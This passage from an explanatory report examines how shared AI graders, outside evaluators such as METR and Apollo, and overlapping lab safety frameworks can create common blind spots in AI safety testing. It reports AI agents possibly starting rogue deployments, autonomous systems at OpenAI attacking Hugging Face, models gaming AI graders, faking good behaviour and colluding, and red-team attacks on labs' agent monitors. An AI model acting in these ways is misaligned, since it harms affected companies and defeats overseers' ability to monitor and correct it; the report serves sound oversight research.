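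Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so even independent graders would often choose the same one, and the chance level is probably too low. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty explains little of the trend with ability. For a lab choosing a second grader, a tempting wrong answer that both graders choose is still a real shared error, and only a faulty question makes them appear to share an error they didn't make.

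Planting a known fault in a model gives researchers a correct answer to check a grader against. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes such an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about what is happening inside another model. The researchers gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle often overlooked the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. Another 20 models, each with a secret word, showed the same pattern.

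This is stronger evidence of a shared blind spot than agreement on exam questions, because the researchers knew what the oracles should have found. The result is also narrower, because each oracle came from the same model as its target, as might happen when a lab uses its own model to check a closely related one. Each oracle caught the other model's fixation, so a checker built from a different model helped in this experiment.

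### Forecasts with shared errors

Forecasts can also be checked for shared errors, because events eventually settle the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation in errors between each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single forecaster with some noise added.

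The correlation of 0.77 does not show that by itself, because independent forecasters of this quality could produce about the same figure. Two independent forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, since both are off by 0.5 in the same direction every time. Better forecasters' errors also correlate, though less, because the outcome is part of both errors. The three models had an average squared error of about 0.175. Two well-calibrated forecasters with that accuracy and separate information would have errors that correlate at 0.70 if the answer was yes to half the questions, and at 0.83 if it was yes to 30% of them.

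The direction of the errors is better evidence of a common bias. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would remove little of that error.

Spiro also tested whether the models' bias had passed to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Forecasts by Metaculus users moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But the users were also moving towards the correct answers, and once Spiro accounted for that, the models' remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it does not rule one out. Metaculus users were much more accurate than the models, which gave them little reason to copy the models' forecasts. The study doesn't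 cover people who check an AI grader's verdicts without knowing the subject well, and they may be easier to sway.

### Judging work that has no answer key

Graders are least reliable where nobody can look up the right answer, as in much safety work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good AI safety research proposals from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

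Other researchers agreed with the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and almost all the others were close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, despite their strong results on other work. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

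The comparison may be unfair to the models. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and had no web search. Unlike the models, the researchers could also talk to each other before settling on a score. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals addressed the same question, models paid too much attention to how closely each one answered it. The researchers' preferences could also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

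Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The model could use the results of each experiment to correct its judgement. A safety grader can sometimes do the same, for example when a program can check whether a hacking attempt worked, but it has no such check when it must decide whether a long conversation was manipulative.

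A model under test may also learn what AI graders rate highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. If this impression is right, a common grader would be a particular problem, because a habit that earns high scores in training could also earn them in the safety test at every lab that uses that grader.

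Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining AI graders with human review, rule-based checks, and graders that have a meaningfully different training history. Such graders are hard to find because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests measuring the error directly by comparing each grader's verdicts on each model with answers known to be correct. For safety tests, that means paying experts to re-mark a sample of the answers. The sample should include some answers that every grader passed, since any failure they all missed would be among those.

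## The same outside evaluators at several labs

An outside evaluator can catch dangers that a lab's own staff overlook. But several labs often use the same evaluator, and METR now has agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A mistake by METR could therefore affect decisions at two of the leading labs.

### Who tests whom

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In 2026, METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

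The AI Security Institute, a UK government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in about two years. In 2024, it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together with its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs to check key risks, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model.

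Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage by AI models. Its *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. A year earlier, Apollo had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) says that staff from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work within the company. Transluce, a nonprofit, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others.

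Commercial firms that test models include Gray Swan and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs). The table gives only examples, so a dash doesn't mean the evaluator has never tested that developer's models.

| Evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol; embedded assessment | Claude Opus 5.5; embedded staff | Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and others | Claude Mythos Preview | Models with downloadable weights |
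| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | o3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek's models |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.6 Sol; embedded assessment | Early Claude Opus 4 | Google and Meta models |
| SecureBio | Virology questions for GPT-5 | Current evaluator | Virology test for xAI's Grok 4 |
| Gray Swan | Attacks on GPT-6 Astra | Public safety benchmarks | Public safety benchmarks |
| Transluce | Embedded assessment | — | — |
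| Goodfire | Embedded assessment | — | — |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | — | — |
| Accenture | — | Embedded evaluation | — |

At least six of the ten evaluators have tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic or supplied questions for such tests. METR covers the most developers, with five. Some overlaps are deeper than others. Gray Swan can run a public benchmark on any model it can buy access to, while METR reads internal documents.

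The evaluators also tend to specialise. SecureBio covers biology, Irregular covers hacking, and Apollo covers deception. A lab with five outside evaluators may therefore have only one for a given danger, and other labs may use the same one.

### METR inside two labs

METR's first long stay at Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR supplied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use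 internal tools.

OpenAI instead grants access for particular questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plans for two METR assessments. In the first, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful attempts). METR can examine saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring data from that run, and will set its own priorities within it. In the second, which the two sides have agreed only in preliminary form, METR would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

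Neither company has given METR complete freedom to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove confidential information from them. METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report came out a week after METR's staff finished their work, so the redactions did not delay it long.

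OpenAI can request redactions too, and can ask evaluators to delay publication. Two of METR's fellow assessors have published further conditions, though METR's own may differ:

- Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.
- Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

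OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce rejects that description of its pilot. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argues that talking to employees helps evaluators find their own blind spots. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

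Anthropic's arrangement looks broader, but outsiders can check little of what METR learned from it. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in late November 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Outsiders found duplicate questions in AdvBench because anyone could read them, but only METR and Anthropic could notice if METR misread the redacted evidence.

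### How one mistake could reach several labs

The simplest way several labs can end up with the same gap in their evaluations is through a common set of tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI lists this measurement among the outside tests of GPT-5. If METR's tasks leave out a dangerous skill, the results won't cover that skill for any developer whose models METR measures this way.

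The UK AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. In a report on models with downloadable weights, the institute acknowledged that these ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. Every model tested on them therefore faced an easier job than it would in a well-defended company. This shared error exaggerates the danger, so it is more likely to cause unnecessary precautions than to let a dangerous model go undetected.

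Evaluators also share software. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR has released its evaluation program, Hawk, for use by others, including a government unit. If a program like this stopped long attempts too early, capable models would appear weaker than they are in every test that used it, even if each evaluator had written its own tasks.

Evaluators can also share a threat model, an account of how harm might occur. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside a company have the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. This danger is worth looking for, but testing for it reveals little about other risks, such as a user seeking help with a weapon.

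Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If Cotra is right, agreement among evaluators is weak evidence that they have found the right tests.

One documented gap was the timing of tests. Until recently, evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. In 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Adding more evaluators at that late stage would not have helped.

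Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was seeking a role inside labs. But evaluators already knew about the limitation. METR had published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025, about a year and a half before the attack. Evaluators could not close the gap without earlier access, which only the labs could give.

Dependence on access could also make evaluators more lenient. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Other labs might be less willing to let in an evaluator known for harsh reports. Transluce does plan to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

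Evaluators have financial and personal ties to labs and to each other. Unlike credit rating agencies, which earn fees from the organisations they rate, METR takes no funding from AI companies. It also takes no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free computing from the companies. The UK institute helps fund METR, so two of the evaluators with the most overlap in the table are not entirely independent of each other.

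METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that METR could not meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. The last point is hard to dispute, since Anthropic grants METR's access voluntarily. The social ties are a reason to suspect bias, but they don't show that METR has misjudged anything.

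A shared evaluator is also a target for attackers because it may hold several labs' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. A successful theft could expose several companies at once, even if every test result were correct.

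### A setup error on the UK's hardest range

On 1 December 2026, the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. It has stronger security controls than the range that Claude Mythos Preview beat in April, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem halted its last attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports.

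The institute had set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models extra access at the start. It had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists these conditions and cautions that the result does not mean anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

Even so, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the two models could compromise a more secure network without human help, using unplanned routes. The institute also considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking.

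The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol helps show how much the error matters. If Sol had the same head start, the extra access was not enough to make the range easy, and the newer models are much better at this. But a perfect score with a head start doesn't show how often they would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

This error probably made the models look more dangerous than they are, so it did not hide a dangerous capability. A different setup mistake, such as breaking a connection that an attack needed, could have made them look safer. The institute expects to test other labs' models, and an unnoticed fault in the range could then distort the results for all of them. In this case, all three models came from OpenAI, and the institute found the error and disclosed it with the results.

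### What a shared evaluator can do

An evaluator that works with several labs can compare them, which no single lab can do. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, with access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. A lab that found this about its own agents could not have known whether its competitors had the same problem.

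The UK institute made a similar comparison in April 2026, when it tested GPT-5.5 soon after Mythos Preview. On its hardest set of hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute inferred that recent gains in hacking ability were not limited to one family of models. If the two labs had used different private tests, each could have reported a large gain, but no one could have told whether the gains were similar.

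Comparison can also reveal problems with a lab's own figures. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, a difference that Anthropic's data alone could not have shown. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

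Evaluators can use what they learn at one lab to decide where to look at the next. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and again reported new vulnerabilities. Confidentiality rules may stop METR from telling OpenAI exactly what it found at Anthropic, but METR's staff still have the experience they gained there.

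METR has also criticised a lab that gives it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research, and judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". Its threat model also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

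METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own earlier tests of the model. Its conclusion is therefore less independent than it looks, because the review would probably have missed anything those tests missed. A second evaluator with different tests would have been a better check on that part of the argument.

METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. Anthropic's framework includes a threshold meant to give early warning of danger from automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. These reviews are good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic. But both times it accepted the company's view that the overall risk was low, so the reviews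 do not show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop.

Sharing an outside evaluator is usually better than having none, because its tests add to the labs' own. Suppose two labs each have a dangerous model, each lab's own test misses the danger 10% of the time, and all tests fail independently. Both labs then miss the danger 1% of the time. Adding one outside evaluator that also misses the danger 10% of the time, and reaches the same verdict at both labs, lowers this to 0.1%. Adding a separate evaluator for each lab would lower it to 0.01%.

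The chance that both labs miss the danger is ten times as high with a shared evaluator as with separate ones, but a tenth of what it is with no evaluator. The chance that at least one lab misses it falls from 19% with no evaluator to about 2% with either shared or separate evaluators. These figures assume that labs act on warnings and that evaluators run their own tests. An evaluator that only reviews a lab's evidence adds less protection, because a flaw in the evidence can mislead both the lab and the evaluator.

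### When two evaluators test the same model

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI had already tested and released all three models, so Anthropic's results gave it a second opinion from people who had written different tests. Anthropic argued that no single team could explore every useful idea for such tests.

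The exercise does not measure how often the two companies miss the same danger, because they did not both look for a known set of dangers in the same models. A competitor has the skills to evaluate a company's models and a reason to look hard for faults, but it may go easy on a company that is about to test its models in return.

Outside evaluators often test the same model without checking each other's conclusions. METR and Apollo both assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. METR measured its ability to complete long tasks, while Apollo looked for deception and sabotage. If Apollo overlooked a form of deception, METR's measurement was unlikely to reveal it.

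Hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra come closer to a real second opinion. The UK institute and Irregular both found it much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on one set of realistic attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. Another set, FrontierCyber, asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
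|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The two evaluators agree on the direction of change but give different impressions of how far it has gone. GPT-6 Astra beat the institute's hardest range in every attempt it completed, so that range can no longer be used to tell whether a later model is better. On Irregular's tasks, the same model failed more than a third of the easy challenges and all of the elite ones.

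These results are compatible because breaking into a simulated company and finding new flaws in real products require different skills. With only Irregular's results, OpenAI might have underestimated the threat to company networks. The institute's results alone would not have shown that some hacking tasks were still beyond the model.

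## Common risk frameworks and the rules built on them

Evaluators find only the dangers they look for, and each lab's safety framework lists the dangers the lab considers most serious. If every framework leaves out the same danger, no lab's policy requires a test for it. The leading labs all list biological and chemical weapons, but they disagree about much of the rest.

### Which dangers the labs list

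METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025 and identifies nine common elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and conditions for halting development or release. However, METR found that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields and don't focus only on catastrophes, while xAI and Magic rely more than most on benchmark scores.

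Two of the frameworks METR compared have since been replaced. The table uses the new versions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), along with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For xAI, it lists the dangers covered in the Grok 4.20 model card.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
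| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Covered |
| Hacking | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Threshold | Covered |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Not a main category |
| AI that undermines human control | Threshold | Studied, no threshold | Threshold | Covered |

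Anthropic's risk framework has no threshold for hacking, but in April 2026 the company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive security work. A lab can therefore act on a danger that its framework leaves out. Anthropic says the framework covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it handles others through its usage policy and separate research.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on manipulation. OpenAI's first framework had a threshold for models persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025 the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour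 in high-stakes situations, as AI News' *DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains* reported.

OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing and reports that an assessment by OpenAI's own o3 model recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to count under the framework.

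These criteria could produce a shared blind spot if other labs used them too. Every lab would exclude dangers that nobody knows how to measure and slow harms that people could later reverse. Emotional dependence on chatbots might be one such slow harm, and none of the three frameworks in the table has a threshold for it. The labs may still test for such harms, as OpenAI does with conversations about self-harm, but their frameworks don't require them to hold back a model because of the results.

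The frameworks also assess one developer's models at a time. A lab could meet every threshold on its list without testing how its agents behave when they interact with another lab's agents.

### Thresholds in words and in numbers

Two labs with the same threshold may use different tests. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be, and another lab could judge differently.

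Anthropic's threshold for automated research looks more exact. A lab crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

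Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, a steady pace of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. If progress from other causes fell to a third of its old rate and AI tripled what remained, the overall pace would not change. The lab would not cross the threshold, even though AI had become responsible for much of its progress. Anthropic excludes this case because such a trend might continue without accelerating, but any lab that copied the definition would have the same gap.

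Defining a threshold by a benchmark score ties it closely to a particular test. In August 2025, xAI's framework allowed the release of a model that was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public honesty benchmark. A flaw in MASK would have affected xAI's release decision and those of any other lab with the same rule.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance, partly because they might miss new risks. It now has to use all the evidence to argue that a model is not close to a threshold. One bad test is therefore less likely to mislead several labs, but an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a score. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out its research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 had required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

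### What happens after a model crosses a threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its Astra model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent, including during training. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and required stronger safeguards. The "Critical" threshold slowed the work and led to more protections, but it did not stop the release.

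OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives Astra's results and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for tighter safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was harder to apply. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR used figures from Anthropic's private risk report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling the policy requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models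 rather than what it had seen in current ones.

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and have AI systems search the records for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It also wants its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. The most demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. They include security against the strongest attackers and controls that even the chief executive could not easily get around.

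On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allows such a pause at any time but requires one only in certain situations that depend on competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability. Most frameworks may still have conditions for halting, as METR found, but Anthropic's have become weaker.

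In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to give an earlier warning than its existing critical levels (Google DeepMind, 2025, in an update to its announcement of the previous version). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this change but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### Safeguards that could fail for the same reason

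Labs usually respond to a dangerous capability with several layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers against misuse: limits on who gets access, real-time filters, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

Two checks can protect less well than one. In Anthropic's example of slower monitoring, a small model scans conversations and sends suspicious ones to a larger model. If the small model misses 10% of dangerous conversations and the large one misses 5% of those it receives, together they miss 14.5%, more than either rate alone. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but a conversation the small model misses never reaches the larger one, so only another layer can catch it.

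Dung and Mai examined whether methods for making AI systems safe could fail for the same reasons. They compared seven methods:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI model's judgements instead.
- Weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor teach a more capable model.
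- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the result.

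The table lists the seven conditions that Dung and Mai considered and the methods that each could defeat. It leaves out three combinations that they judged unclear.

| Condition | Methods it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
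| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training for good behaviour carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

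RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current models, but five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have the same weaknesses in this analysis, so using both would give a lab little extra protection against these conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, the last condition in the table. Dung and Mai therefore see promise in combining them, although nobody has shown that debate works in training a leading model.

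The analysis can't show how likely any of these failures is. A method counts as vulnerable if a condition creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, which could mean 1% or 90%. The amount of overlap also depends on how the researchers divide up the conditions. Splitting one shared weakness into two would make the methods look more alike without changing the risk.

Some of the paper's judgements are uncertain. In their summary table, Dung and Mai list iterated amplification as free of the risks from faked good behaviour and collusion, but in the text they describe both as possible problems. They call their work exploratory and left out monitoring and safety evaluations. Their results are a good reason to ask whether two safeguards have the same weakness, but don't provide a value for β, the share of failures with a common cause.

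Labs may choose methods with the same weaknesses because those methods are less expensive or reduce performance less. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in common with these methods, but a developer using them would probably spend much more money or lose much more performance. A lab that worries about falling behind has a reason to avoid them, and so do its competitors.

### What the law requires

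Company frameworks came before the laws, and GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If the companies overlooked a danger, lawmakers who borrowed from their frameworks could have overlooked it too.

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", by which the Act means large-scale harm from the most capable models, even if only one model causes it. The chapter names four risks:

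- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- hacking
- harmful manipulation

Companies that sign must also look for other risks, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. They can choose methods such as question sets, red-teaming and simulations, but the testing must be at least state of the art. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they can't find any despite an early search or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. That comparison with a safe model depends partly on benchmark scores, so a bad benchmark could hide a danger and also remove the outside evaluation that might have found it.

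SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, leaves more to the companies. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers choose their own thresholds and tests. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but don't have to hire any.

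Both laws leave room for different methods, and the EU code may fill a gap in a company's framework. OpenAI's own framework dropped harmful manipulation, but the company agreed to assess it by signing the code. California's SB 53 does not name manipulation as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document, published in May, how its practices fit the code and SB 53. Anthropic also uses separate documents where legal requirements differ from its policy.

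The law could still push labs towards the same tests. A company that must show its testing is state of the art has good reason to choose a method that the regulator has already accepted. Under SB 53, developers must explain how they take account of standards and industry best practice, which encourages them to do what others do. The EU's Solvency II rules can similarly narrow insurers' choice of catastrophe models without requiring a particular one. Neither AI law limits how many developers may depend on one test or evaluator.

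Laws also tend to change more slowly than company policies. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four times by July. Some of those changes made its commitments clearer and others made them more flexible, so faster change is not always good for safety. But a company that discovers a danger its policy doesn't cover can add it within weeks, while a legislature may take years.

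### Common thresholds and the race between labs

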